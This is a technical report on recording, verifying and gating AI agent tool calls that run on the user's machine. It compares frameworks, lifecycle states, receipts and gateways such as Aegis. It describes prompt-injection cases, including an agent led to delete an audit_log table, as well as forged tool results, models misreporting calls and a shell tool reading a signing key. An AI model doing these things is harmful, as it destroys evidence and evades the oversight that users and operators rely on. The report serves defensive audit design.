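# Evidence and audit trails for AI agent tool calls executed on the client

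## How a tool call reaches the user's machine, and who can see what

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and ordinary programs carry them out through tools, which are named operations such as reading a file, running a shell command or sending an email. Many agents run on a company's servers but work on files, browser tabs and programs on the user's computer, so their tools often run on the user's side. The company's servers then hold a record of the action the model requested and the reply that came back, but no direct record of the action itself. An audit trail has to fill that gap by recording which action ran, under whose permission, and what it changed. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether this record should come from the software on the user's machine, a separate component that can block calls, the service that receives the call, or the changed state of the machine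 itself.

### From text to action

A language model only produces text, so it cannot delete a file or take any other action by itself. To give the model a tool, a developer supplies a schema that gives the tool's name, what it does and which arguments it accepts. When the model calls the tool, it emits the name and a set of arguments, usually in JSON (a common text format for structured data), and stops. This output is only a proposal until another program reads it and runs the matching code.

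Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, describes tool use as a loop. The developer's application sends the model the conversation and the tool schemas. The model responds with one or more tool calls, and the application runs them and sends back their outputs with the conversation so far. The loop repeats until the model stops for a reason other than a tool call. The model never receives the tool's code; it continues from the schema and the returned output.

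Anthropic sorts tools by where their code runs. Web search and code execution run on Anthropic's servers, and the response includes a record of what ran and what came back. Tools that developers define run in the developer's application, and Anthropic says they account for the vast majority of tool traffic. Anthropic publishes only the schema for its shell, file-editing, desktop and browser tools, which also run in the developer's application. Anthropic calls the last two groups "client-executed", but the client can be any program that calls its interface, including a server in another company's data centre.

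A hosted agent adds one more hop, the agent service, which is the remote software that holds the conversation, calls the model and sends proposed calls onward. The client runtime is the program on the user's side that receives a proposed call, runs it and returns a result. For audit purposes, a client-executed tool call is one that the model proposes and the client runtime runs. When the agent service runs a tool itself, its operator controls the code, the machine and the log, and can inspect them if something seems wrong. The operator doesn't control any of these when the call runs on the client.

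Developers accept this because some tools work only on the user's machine. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, points to geolocation, clipboard access and file pickers, which all depend on the user's live browser. Letta's *Client-side tool execution* describes a coding agent that is hosted on a remote server but runs shell commands on a developer's laptop. Letta compares this with the alternative of uploading the local files to the server and exposing private interfaces to it.

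### The handoff, step by step

Suppose a user asks a hosted agent to tidy a laptop, and the model proposes deleting the folder `reports/old`, which holds 12 files. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes an open-source system that handles such calls in a particularly simple way. The service keeps the reasoning and conversation history in one place and lets tools run elsewhere. The deletion would go as follows.

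1. The program on the laptop, which Zhang and Jiang call the session driver, sends the user's request to the service. It can attach a description of the delete tool, which the service stores with the session. The description marks the tool as one that the service will never execute.
2. The service passes the conversation and the tool description to the model. The model emits a call to the delete tool with the argument `reports/old`.
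3. The service finishes the request normally and returns the call to the driver as pending.
4. The driver runs the deletion on the laptop.
5. The driver sends a new request with the result and the same session identifier. The service adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues.

The session identifier links the two requests. According to *Agent Service*, mz24cn's repository page for the project, a caller passes "new" to open a session or an existing identifier to resume one, and the service keeps a conversation file for each session.

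Linglong's service can also run a tool on another machine by forwarding the call to a "child", a copy of itself installed on, say, a GPU server. The service then waits for the child's result inside its own tool loop, with a default timeout of 600 seconds for calls through a tunnel. In the client handoff, there is no loop to wait in because the request has already ended. Zhang and Jiang point out that the service's cap on tool rounds, normally 200, applies to a single request and resets with the next one, so the driver has to keep its own count. The debugging tool they built on the handoff has a default limit of 80 handoffs.

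Retries are more troublesome. The debugging tool repeats a request once if the connection fails, and it removes duplicate calls within a batch by their identifiers. Zhang and Jiang note that these measures do not guarantee that each call takes effect exactly once. If the laptop deletes the folder but loses its connection before sending the result, the service still has a pending call, just as it would if the laptop had never received the call. If the deletion then runs again, the tool finds no folder and returns an error, and the conversation records a failure for a deletion that worked.

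Other products hand over calls similarly. The agent server from Mezmo, a monitoring software company, ends its response stream with a notice that tool calls are waiting. The client runs them with all the privileges of the logged-in user and submits the results in a follow-up message. Letta reuses its human approval feature for the handoff. The server sends an approval request, and the client replies with the tool's output and a status of "success" or "error" instead of a person's yes or no. Because this one message serves as both the approval and the result, Letta's server receives no separate evidence that anyone agreed to the call.

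Zhang and Jiang state that Linglong has neither approval for individual tools nor a sandbox. Their evidence is limited to regression tests, 40 of which cover the debugger and the client-side tools. The system is a good example of the handoff, but it was not meant as a model of how to audit one.

### What each party can observe

Four more stages come between the proposal and the result. Validation checks that the proposal fits the tool's schema and the rules in force. Approval is a decision, made outside the model by a person or a policy, that the proposal may run. At dispatch, the client runtime hands the approved call to the code that runs it. The effect is the change the call made, in this case the disappearance of a folder and its files, whereas the result is what the client runtime reports about the call.

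The table follows the folder example through a handoff like Linglong's, with an approval prompt added on the laptop. It assumes that no one does any extra reporting. The outside service is any third party the call involves. In the folder example, it could be a cloud storage provider that mirrors the laptop's files.

| Stage | Model | Agent service | Client runtime | User | Outside service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
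| Proposal | The name and arguments it emits | The same, with the whole conversation | The call, once the service sends it | Whatever the client displays | Nothing |
| Validation | Nothing, unless an error comes back | Its own checks only | Its own checks, including where the path leads on this disk | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| Approval | Nothing, unless a refusal comes back | Nothing, unless the client reports the decision | The prompt it displayed and the answer, or the rule it applied | The prompt and their own answer; nothing if a policy decided | Nothing |
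| Dispatch | Nothing | Nothing; the call stays pending | The exact operation and its time | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| Effect | Nothing | Nothing | The operating system's reply, and the folder if the program inspects it | The missing folder, if they look | The deletions that reach its own copy |
| Result | The returned text | The returned text and its time of arrival | What it observed and what it sent | The client's display or the agent's summary | Nothing |

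The agent service can see everything in the first row and the message in the last, but it cannot see dispatch or effect. The client runtime has the best view of the middle rows, but its evidence is less conclusive because it is also the program an auditor would most want to check. The storage provider has a narrow but independent view. It could confirm that 12 files vanished from the laptop's account at a certain minute, without knowing that a model was involved. A user who clicks "yes" on a prompt that reads "Delete reports/old?" has agreed only to a path, and learns of the 12 files only if the client counts them first.

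No column shows why the model proposed the deletion. The user may have wanted it, or the model may have read a web page or file containing planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Mezmo warns its customers that the server cannot distinguish a legitimate request from an injected one. The client runtime is no better able to, because it may receive only a tool name and a path.

### The returned result is a claim

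The agent service can receive the same text, "Deleted reports/old (12 files)", in four different cases. The laptop may have deleted that folder and its 12 files. It may have deleted a different folder of the same name, because `reports/old` is a relative path and the client runtime sets the directory it starts from. It may have deleted only 11 files because one was locked, and the tool's code returned its usual success message anyway. Or someone may have modified the client so that it deletes nothing and reports success.

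Zhang and Jiang conclude that two machines can share a path string without sharing the files. This is a practical concern because when Linglong forwards work to a child machine that lacks the requested workspace, the current version falls back to the child's default workspace and records a warning. In Letta's sample code, the client program writes the tool's output and sets the status, and the agent continues as if the tool had run normally.

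*Trusted Message History*, by the maintainers of the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes the general problem. An agent treats its message history as trusted input. If part of that history comes from a source the application does not control, it may include tool results that the application never produced. These forged results can misstate what a tool returned and steer the model's next step. The maintainers recommend building the history only from the application's own messages or from storage that only the application can write to.

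A client-executed call can follow that advice only partly. The service can keep the earlier messages in its own storage, as Linglong does, so that the laptop cannot rewrite the proposal later. A design in which the client resends the whole conversation at every turn loses this protection. The service can also check that a result answers a pending call, but the content of the result still has to come from the laptop, because the tool ran only there. Once the result is in the history, it may be repeated. For example, the model may read that 12 files are gone and tell the user so, and a later summary may repeat it. An auditor would then find the statement in three places, all based on the laptop's one report.

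### "Client" and "server" in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for connecting models to tools, uses "client" and "server" differently from this report, which makes it easy to place a record on the wrong machine. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the AI application, which coordinates the model and handles the user's consent. A client is a component inside the host that maintains a connection to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may be a local process or a remote service. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of a filesystem server that Claude Desktop starts on the user's machine. The program that deletes `reports/old` from the laptop's disk may therefore well be an MCP "server", although it runs on the client side of the handoff.

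A hosted agent can also split the host's duties between the agent service, which holds the conversation and calls the model, and the client runtime, which displays the consent prompt and keeps the connections to local MCP servers. The client runtime passes the deletion request to another process and waits for its reply, so it too relies on a report of the effect unless it inspects the folder.

The MCP server has little context for what it does because, by design, the full conversation stays with the host. The release announced on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also made the core of the protocol stateless, so each request carries everything needed to process it and the server infers nothing from earlier ones. A local filesystem server could log the path and time of a deletion, but not the user's request that led to it. The same release deprecates the protocol's own logging feature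 and directs developers to a program's error stream or to OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording how software runs. Connecting a deletion to a conversation requires passing a shared identifier between the host and the server and recording it on both sides.

### Logs, audit trails and evidence

Most agent software already writes logs, but keeping a debugging log for longer does not make it an audit trail. A debugging log helps a developer find a fault. It can leave out whatever the developer finds uninteresting, and its reader usually trusts the machine that wrote it. For the deletion, it might hold one line with the tool's name, the word "ok" and a duration in milliseconds.

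An audit trail must meet a stricter standard than a debugging log. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions, the most demanding of which requires a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine a transaction "from inception to results". The single line in the debugging log doesn't meet that standard, because nobody could tell from it what the user asked for, who approved the deletion or which folder the path led to. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, adds that the trail must be "independently verifiable". This is hard to achieve for a client-executed call because the program that would naturally write the trail is the one being examined.

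Evidence is a broader category than an audit trail and includes anything that bears on whether a particular statement is true. An audit trail entry can be evidence that the 12 files are gone, and so can a backup from the previous night that still lists them, or the storage provider's own count. The value of each piece of evidence depends on who produced it and who could have altered it since.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a record's origin from its assurance, meaning its protection against later changes. The origin may be instrumented (the software emitted the record while running), inferred (a person or a model worked it out later) or declared (the agent asserted it about itself). Wang and colleagues consider declared records the weakest. The result of a client-executed call does not fit neatly into these categories. It may be a good instrumented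 record on the user's laptop, but the agent service receives a statement it cannot check. The monitoring and provenance systems compared in the survey do not report signing or other protection against tampering, so their traces are only as trustworthy as the party that holds them. The survey covers a curated set of 71 works, so better-protected systems may exist outside it. Wang and colleagues also note that the reader and the producer of a trace are often different parties in an audit, as is normally the case when a company examines what happened on a customer's laptop.

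### Hashes, signatures and hash chains

Most proposals for protecting these records rely on three cryptographic tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. According to NIST's *Hash function*, it should be computationally infeasible to find an input that yields a given new output, or to find two different inputs with the same output. Two parties can therefore compare hashes instead of the data. A hash of a call's arguments is called an argument digest. If the digest at approval equals the digest at dispatch, the arguments did not change in between. Both sides must first write the arguments in the same fixed format, because even an extra space changes the hash.

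A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify it. According to NIST's *digital signature*, this protects the data's authenticity and integrity, but not its confidentiality. Chen, Moody and colleagues explain in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* that the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed. If the laptop signs the statement "12 files deleted", a valid signature establishes that someone with access to the laptop's key signed those words, but not that the files were deleted.

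A hash chain protects the order and content of a whole log. With each entry *r*ₙ, the log stores *h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁), where *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. A change to the third entry alters *h*₃ and every later hash, so anyone who saved the last hash before the edit can detect it. The chain does not reveal actions that were never logged.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method that requires little computation and protects the log entries a machine writes before an attacker captures it. The attacker cannot read those entries, and cannot change or destroy them without detection. The method does not protect anything the machine writes after its capture, so if someone tampers with the client runtime before its first entry, none of the log is protected.

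## First view: the client's own software should run and record every stage

One option is to have the client runtime keep the record, because it has the most direct access to each call between its arrival and its result. If the runtime writes the record as it works, it can use a state machine, which moves each call through a fixed set of states, and refuse any step that skips one. This keeps an unapproved deletion from reaching the code that deletes files. Any other record keeper has to reconstruct the sequence from messages, some of which arrive late or not at all.

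### How current frameworks split the stages

Helix Agents, an open-source framework, keeps its record on the server, and that record can miss what happens in the browser. The framework offers approval gates, which pause a tool until a person agrees, and client-executed tools, which run in the user's browser. According to Helix Agents' *Approval Gates*, a tool that needs approval always runs on the server, and defining a tool with both features throws an error. A developer who wants a confirmation before a browser action therefore has to write one in the browser code, and Helix's server receives neither the question nor the answer. If the user refuses, the browser can only submit an error with text that the developer chose, such as "user_cancelled", in the same field that would report a disk fault.

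Helix's server can also lose track of calls that ran. Helix Agents' *Client-Executed Tools* describes one case in which the browser completes the action but cannot deliver the result. The server waits for the call's deadline, five minutes by default, and then tells the model that the tool failed. In another case, the user stops the agent while a call is pending. The server rejects any later result without storing it and, at the start of the next turn, marks the call as not executed. If the browser had already made the change, the conversation is now wrong, and only a record in the browser could correct it. Helix logs the start and end of each client-executed call, but at a "debug" level that production systems usually switch off.

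Think, an agent framework from the hosting and network company Cloudflare, has a built-in approval flow for browsers connected directly to the agent. Cloudflare's *Client tools* explains that this flow does not apply when one agent delegates to another through a remote procedure call (a request to run a function in another program). The delegating program runs each client tool immediately, so Cloudflare tells developers who need approval to put the check inside the function that runs the tool. If the platform shuts down the delegated agent during a call, Think marks the call as an error and the model continues. Cloudflare also notes that aborting the turn does not cancel a client tool that is already running. An auditor therefore cannot tell from "error" or "aborted" alone whether the tool finished.

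TanStack AI, a library for building AI chat applications, comes closer to the first view. According to TanStack's *Tool Approval*, approval works the same way for server and browser tools, except for where the tool runs afterwards. A browser tool without the approval setting never pauses. TanStack's *Tool Architecture* lists seven states for a call: three while the arguments arrive, then `approval-requested`, `approval-responded`, `complete` and `error`.

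These states work well for a chat window, but they give an auditor too little detail in two cases. A denied call ends as `error`, so the auditor has to check a separate outcome field to tell a refusal from a fault. No state marks that a tool has started, so an approved call shows `approval-responded` both while it waits to run and while it is running. TanStack's older guide, *Tool Approval Flow*, did list an `executing` state.

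The difference between an approved call and a started one has caused trouble in practice. The April 2026 version of TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* describes a race condition in which a user approved a second call while the response to the first was still streaming. The browser stored the approval, but a flag suppressed the follow-up request, so the tool never ran. TanStack fixed this with a second flag and has since redesigned the flow. The server can now work without storage by rebuilding the paused call from the history the browser sends back. TanStack warns that this mode does not prevent replays, guarantee that a call runs exactly once, or survive a restart. A supporter of the first view would point out that the browser already holds the only copy of the pending call, so it may as well store it properly.

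### Metere's four states

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) sets out a lifecycle of this kind. The paper is about "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads, but the lifecycle works for any runtime that can step in before a tool runs. It applies to irreversible calls, which the runtime cannot undo by itself, such as sending an email or making a deletion that bypasses the runtime's undo buffer. The call in the folder example would pass through four states.

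1. **Request.** The agent emits the operation, its arguments and its stated reasoning. The runtime appends a request record to the log.
2. **Decide.** A component that Metere calls the broker approves or denies the request. The runtime appends a decision record with the answer and the broker's identity.
3. **Execute.** If the broker approved, the runtime deletes the folder. It then appends an "executed" record if the deletion worked or an "error" record if it did not.
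4. **Audit.** The runtime writes nothing new here. A request identifier, which all the earlier records share, links them into one trace.

The broker can be a person at a prompt, a policy file that the model cannot reach, or a remote service. Metere lets the broker approve a call automatically when a trusted signer has vouched for the skill and the skill's signed description covers the action. Without the broker's identity in the record, an auditor could mistake an automatic approval for a person's consent. Metere also puts the records in a hash chain and forbids any setting that turns off the gate or the log.

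Metere's decision has only two values, and a prompt that nobody answers in time counts as a denial, so the log doesn't distinguish a refusal from a timeout. The lifecycle also has no record between the decision and the outcome, which is a problem if the program crashes in between.

### A lifecycle with every ending

A fuller set of endings appears in Schrock (2026), in *The EMILIA Protocol*. This is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Schrock wrote it for an agent company, and it has no status as a standard. It includes a state for calls that may or may not have taken effect, which Schrock names INDETERMINATE and which appears below as "unknown". Adding it and the frameworks' special cases to Metere's sequence gives this diagram:

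```
proposed ──> validated ──> approved ──> started ──┬──> succeeded
   │             │             │                  ├──> partial
   v             v             v                  ├──> failed
invalid       denied        expired               └──> unknown
              expired       cancelled                     │
              cancelled                            (after a check)

v

succeeded, partial or failed
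```

The table applies the endings to the 12 files in `reports/old`.

| State | How the call gets there | Could this call have removed files? | What a repeat requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | The proposal breaks the schema or a rule | No | A corrected proposal |
| Denied | A person or policy refuses | No | A new proposal and a new decision |
| Expired | The deadline passes before the deletion starts | No | A new approval |
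| Cancelled | Someone withdraws the call before the deletion starts | No | A new proposal |
| Succeeded | All 12 files are gone | Yes, all of them | Nothing; the runtime returns the stored result |
| Partial | Some of the files are gone | Yes, some of them | A new call for the remaining files |
| Failed | The tool stops with an error and all 12 files remain | No | An approval that is still valid |
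| Unknown | The deletion started and the log has no outcome | Possibly | A check of the folder |

Denial needs its own state because software otherwise records it as a success or a failure. Helix stores the same refusal as a failed result on two of its runtimes and as a successful result on three others. On those three, an interface that reads the success flag would show a refused deletion as successful. Helix Agents lists the discrepancy as unresolved.

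A call can expire after approval as well as before it. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* gives typical waits ranging from minutes, for a question that a tool server sends during a request, to months or years, for an approval inside a long-running workflow. A folder that held 12 old reports in March may hold different files by June, so an approval needs a deadline for starting the call.

Cancellation, however, is only possible before the call starts. Once the deletion is running, a click on "stop" is worth logging, but the call still has to reach one of the outcomes on the right of the diagram. TanStack makes a related distinction between rejecting a call and cancelling it. After a rejection, the model receives the user's refusal, whereas a cancellation drops the question unanswered.

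Neither Metere nor Schrock defines a state for partial effects. But deleting a folder of 12 files is a series of deletions, and one locked file can leave 11 deleted and one in place. If the runtime could record only "succeeded" or "failed", either record would be wrong.

### A crash after the deletion

Suppose the laptop writes the following log and loses power just after the last file disappears.

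```
14:02:07  call 41  proposed    delete reports/old
14:02:07  call 41  validated   /home/ana/reports/old, 12 files
14:02:15  call 41  approved    by ana
14:02:15  call 41  started     list of the 12 files saved
          (the deletion finishes, then the power fails)
```

When the laptop restarts, the log contains no outcome. The runtime can't conclude that the deletion failed, because the power could have gone out at several other points and left a similar log. The table compares a log with Metere's records and a log with a "started" record.

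| When the power fails | Files left | Metere's records | With a "started" record |
|---|---|---|---|
| After approval, before the runtime starts the call | 12 | Request, decision | Approved and never started |
| After the "started" record, before the first deletion | 12 | Request, decision | Started, outcome unknown |
| During the deletion | 1 to 11 | Request, decision | Started, outcome unknown |
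| After the last deletion, before the outcome record | 0 | Request, decision | Started, outcome unknown |

Metere's records are the same in all four rows, so the runtime would have to treat every approved call without an outcome as one that may have run. The "started" record distinguishes the first row, where the runtime can safely go ahead because nothing happened. The other three rows remain unresolved, but the runtime can use the record to identify which calls to check.

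This works only if the runtime writes the record before it changes the first file. If it deletes first and writes afterwards, a crash in between makes the deletion look as if it never started. The record must also be on disk by then, because an entry still in memory is lost if the power fails. Schrock requires the program to durably record its intent before it contacts the tool or outside service, and after a restart to treat a call as unknown unless it can show that the call never started. Databases use the same technique, called write-ahead logging, to recover from crashes.

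A retry then needs a few checks in order:

1. The runtime looks up the call's identifier and compares the argument digest with the recorded one. If the identifier matches and the digest does not, this is a different call and the runtime refuses it.
2. If the log has an outcome, the runtime returns it without running anything.
3. If the log has an approval and no "started" record, the runtime can run the call, provided the approval is still valid and no other call has used it.
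4. If the log has a "started" record and no outcome, the runtime compares the folder with the saved list of files. It appends what it finds as a new record, marked as a finding after a restart.

The check in step 4 shows what is on the disk now, but not necessarily what call 41 did, because Ana could have emptied the folder by hand after the restart. The runtime should therefore leave the original gap in the log and add the finding after it.

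Deletions need the checks too, because repeating one can delete new files. TanStack advises developers to make tools idempotent, which means that running them several times has the same effect as running them once. Deleting a folder by its path is idempotent only as long as nobody creates a new folder there. If Ana creates a new `reports/old` at 14:10 and the runtime repeats call 41 at 14:15, it deletes files that she never agreed to delete. The runtime can avoid this by deleting only the 12 files on the saved list, after checking that each is still the same file.

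Emails and payments are harder because the runtime can't inspect the result on its own disk. Many services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognise and ignore a repeated request. Schrock considers such a key useful but insufficient, and still requires a durable local record and confirmation from the service. Tools that run on Helix's own servers carry a similar risk. Helix Agents warns that on two of its runtimes an approved tool can run again after a storage fault, so a tool that adds an entry to a list may add it twice.

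The model can also cause a repeat by itself. When Helix reports a timeout for a call that actually ran, the model receives an ordinary failure and may propose the same action again. The new proposal has a new identifier, so a lookup by identifier doesn't find the earlier call. Helix Agents keeps a marker for each completed call, by default for 24 hours, and answers a duplicate result with "already completed". This keeps a second copy of the result out of the conversation, but it doesn't stop the browser from acting on a new proposal. A client runtime with its own log could search for unresolved calls with the same tool and argument digest, and prompt the user before continuing.

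### One lifecycle or separate records

Schrock's draft also contains an objection to the first view. A valid signature, a current credential, satisfied evidence requirements and an observed effect are "different facts", and Schrock considers confusing them the main way such a system fails. In the log above, four statements about call 41 look alike and share one column, which could lead a reader to trust them equally. "Validated" records a check of the path that the runtime performed itself. "Approved by ana" records a click, which could have come from Ana, someone else at her keyboard or a program. A later "succeeded" line would record what the operating system returned.

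Schrock therefore keeps separate states for evidence that has passed its own checks, evidence that refers to the right action, evidence that meets the reader's requirements, and the decision to go ahead. Further states cover the use of one-time permission, the start of the call and its outcome. A program may move a call from one state to the next only after a separate check. Whoever relies on the record chooses which keys and rules to trust, and the record cannot change that choice. Under these rules, Ana's approval could be a document signed with her own key, so an auditor could verify it without trusting the runtime's log.

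Supporters of the first view can reply that a lifecycle can link these facts without merging them. Each state has its own record, author and kind of evidence, and the request identifier establishes only that they concern the same call. Schrock's own design largely supports this reply. The draft draws the whole process as one flow that ends in "separate, linked records", and it assigns each action to exactly one state machine, which starts the call and records the outcome. A companion draft, *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026), makes the executor, the program that performs the action, responsible for joining the evidence to the effect. For a client-executed call, that program is the client runtime.

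The separation also helps when someone reverses an action. If Ana restores the folder from a backup, the log should contain a new call that refers to call 41. In Schrock's scheme, a remedy is a new action, with its own approval and outcome, that leaves the original record unchanged. An auditor can then see that the files were missing between the deletion and the restoration.

The remaining disagreement is about who writes the records. A lifecycle can keep approval and effect in separate records even if one program writes both. The reply therefore answers the worry about confusion, but if the auditor suspects the runtime itself, a separate record helps only if another party wrote or signed it. Ana's signed approval would meet that condition, but the runtime alone would still write the "started" and "succeeded" records.

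### Receipts that the runtime issues

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, gives each call a separate receipt while leaving the runtime in charge. The purpose is to catch models that misreport their tools, for example by claiming a call that never happened or by giving the wrong number of results. In Basu's system, NabaOS, the runtime runs the tool and stores a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the inputs, a hash of the raw output, the number of results, some extracted facts, a timestamp and the duration. It then computes a tag with a secret key *K*:

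tag = HMAC-SHA256(*K*, id | tool name | input hash | output hash | timestamp)

HMAC is a hash that takes a secret key as well as the data, so nobody without the key can compute the correct tag. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key. In its reply, it labels each factual claim with its kind of source and the receipt that supports it. A checking program then looks up the receipt, recomputes the tag and compares the claim with the stored fields. If the model tells Ana that it deleted 12 files and the receipt has a count of 11, the program flags the claim.

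Basu's printed formula for the tag omits the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate the tag. Someone could therefore edit the stored count from 11 to 12 and the tag would still be valid. A checker who still has the raw output could notice the change, because the tag covers that output's hash, but a checker with only the receipt could not. Adding the missing fields to the formula would fix this.

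Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated agent responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It detected 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses, adding about 12 milliseconds per response. The best alternative tested, a classifier based on response features, detected 68% and wrongly flagged 10%. NabaOS's detection rate varied by type of error, from 94.2% for invented tool calls to 78.4% for invented sources.

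These figures need some caution. The benchmark has 200 examples of each of the six error types, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six, about 87%, but Basu reports 91%. Basu also describes the detection of invented calls as deterministic, since a made-up receipt identifier matches nothing, yet about 6% of these errors went undetected. Basu doesn't explain why, but the program probably fails at times to find the claim in the model's text. The errors were also planted by rule, and Basu acknowledges that real ones may be subtler. The result supports the idea that a runtime's records can expose a model's false reports, but it doesn't measure how well those records resist falsification by anyone who controls the runtime.

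Anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one, because HMAC, unlike a digital signature, uses the same secret key to make a tag and to check it. If only the laptop has the key *K*, the agent service can't verify the laptop's receipts. If the laptop shares *K* with the service, the service can check them, but an outside auditor who finds a valid tag can't tell which of the two made it. Giving the auditor the key adds a third possible forger. HMAC suits a program that checks its own earlier records, which is the use Basu designed the receipts for.

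Basu assumes that the model cannot obtain the key, but on a laptop, a model with a shell tool can propose commands that read any file the user can read, including a key in the user's home folder. The runtime would have to keep the key somewhere its tools cannot reach, such as under a separate account.

The receipts have the same gap as Metere's lifecycle. The runtime can compute the output hash only after the tool returns, so the crash at 14:02 would leave no receipt for the deleted folder. Basu states that the runtime issues exactly one receipt per call, but this can be true only for calls that return.

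### When the recorded party keeps the record

The main objection to the first view is that the auditor receives every record from the program being audited. A modified client could log a proposal, an approval and a successful deletion without touching the folder, or delete the folder and log nothing. Hash chains offer little protection here, because a program that holds the whole log can recompute every hash. Metere excludes attackers who have compromised the runtime, the signing key or the log's storage, and Basu accepts that a stolen key lets an attacker forge receipts. Schrock states that a log the operator controls is not, by itself, portable evidence against a dishonest or unavailable operator.

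Supporters can answer that many investigations involve no dishonest operator. Ana has no reason to forge her own log if she wants to know why her files are gone, and neither does a company investigating a fault on its own laptops. An honest client's record would contain traces of all the errors in the examples above, such as a locked file, a lost reply, a repeated deletion or a path that led to the wrong folder. The agent service could not detect several of these. Schrock also accepts this case, and recommends ordinary logging where everyone involved belongs to one trusted organisation and nobody needs to export the evidence.

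The answer also covers a misbehaving model, as long as the runtime behaves correctly. If a planted instruction in a web page leads the model to propose the deletion, the runtime still records the path, the approval and the outcome. The log needs the same protection as the key, since a shell command could otherwise delete the log along with the reports.

It does not cover a dispute between the user and the company that runs the agent service. Suppose Ana claims compensation from the company because, she says, its agent deleted her reports without asking. She has reason to doubt a log line that reads "approved by ana", since the company wrote the client software. If that line is missing, the company has reason to doubt the log, because Ana controls the laptop.

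## Second view: a gate outside the agent should decide and keep the record

A gate is a component between the model's proposed tool call and the code that runs it. The gate can allow the call, hold it for a person to review, or refuse it, and supporters of the second view want the gate to write the record too. If neither Ana nor the company controls the gate, its record could help settle a dispute in which both distrust the client's log.

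The main argument for a gate is that a log written after a call cannot stop it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback, some of which contains planted instructions. The model responds with a database command that reads the user table and then deletes a table named `audit_log`. A monitoring tool could record the command after it ran, but any records in that table would already be gone.

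A gate that decides on every call also has most of what an auditor needs to know about the approval: the call, the rule and the decision. It can also block any action it cannot record. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that writes its evidence to an append-only store, which accepts new entries but no edits. If the gateway cannot reach the store, it denies the action.

### The reference monitor

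The idea dates from the era of shared mainframes. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on computers whose users had different security clearances. Many of these users could write their own programs, so the study assumed that one of them might be hostile. It recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

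1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson showed how a real system failed to meet these requirements. The hardware of a Honeywell computer confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system, GCOS III, ran mostly with this check switched off, even when acting for a user. That broke the second requirement. Counting GCOS III as part of the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Anderson concluded that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself.

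These requirements matter even more when the gate also keeps the record. A call that bypasses the gate leaves no entry, and anyone who can alter the gate can change what it records. If the gate is too large to verify, an auditor cannot rule out that it logs some calls incorrectly.

They also exclude a rule in the model's prompt, such as "never delete files without asking". *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which analyses agents as if they were operating systems, points out that such a rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control. That text can override even a carefully worded rule.

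### Aegis, from interception to record

Aegis, a system by Yuan and colleagues, is a fairly complete example of a gate. It works with 14 agent frameworks, and a developer can add it to a Python program with two lines of code. Each tool call passes through six steps.

1. **Interception.** Aegis modifies the software development kit (SDK), the library through which the client calls the model. When a response contains a tool call, the modified library sends the tool's name and arguments to a gateway and pauses the program.
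2. **Extraction.** The gateway collects all the text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 strings. If it reaches a limit, it marks the call as suspicious, so burying an attack more deeply does not hide it.
3. **Risk scan.** The gateway compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database injection and paths that climb out of their folder. The text counts for more than the tool's name, which makes it harder to disguise a dangerous call with a harmless label.
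4. **Policy check.** The gateway applies the operator's rules to the arguments. One sample rule rejects any database query that contains words such as DELETE or DROP.
5. **Decision.** A broken rule blocks the call, and a high risk rating holds it for a reviewer. The gateway allows everything else. During a hold, the SDK checks for an answer every two seconds, for up to five minutes.
6. **Record.** Aegis adds the call to a hash chain and signs the entry with a key specific to that agent.

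In the code that Yuan and colleagues print, the hash in the last step covers the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, but not the decision. Someone could therefore change a stored "block" to "allow", and both the hash and the signature would still be valid. As with Basu's receipts, adding the missing field to the hash would fix this.

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls. It blocked all the attacks and wrongly stopped 6 of the harmless calls, or 1.2%. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, which is negligible next to the second or more that a model typically takes to respond. They measured this on a local installation, so a gateway in another data centre would add a network round trip.

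Aegis's perfect score on attacks is weak evidence that it would catch new ones. Yuan and colleagues built the suite from documented techniques, the same ones the patterns detect, and they acknowledge that Aegis may miss unfamiliar variants. Even a perfect score on 48 randomly sampled attacks would be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%, and these attacks were not randomly sampled. No attacker had the chance to study the patterns and adapt, either.

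The false-alarm rate is also hard to generalise, because all six false alarms were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common injection trick. The rate for another agent could depend heavily on how often it writes such queries. None of these tests measured whether the log was complete or resisted tampering, so the figures are better evidence for Aegis as a filter than as a record keeper.

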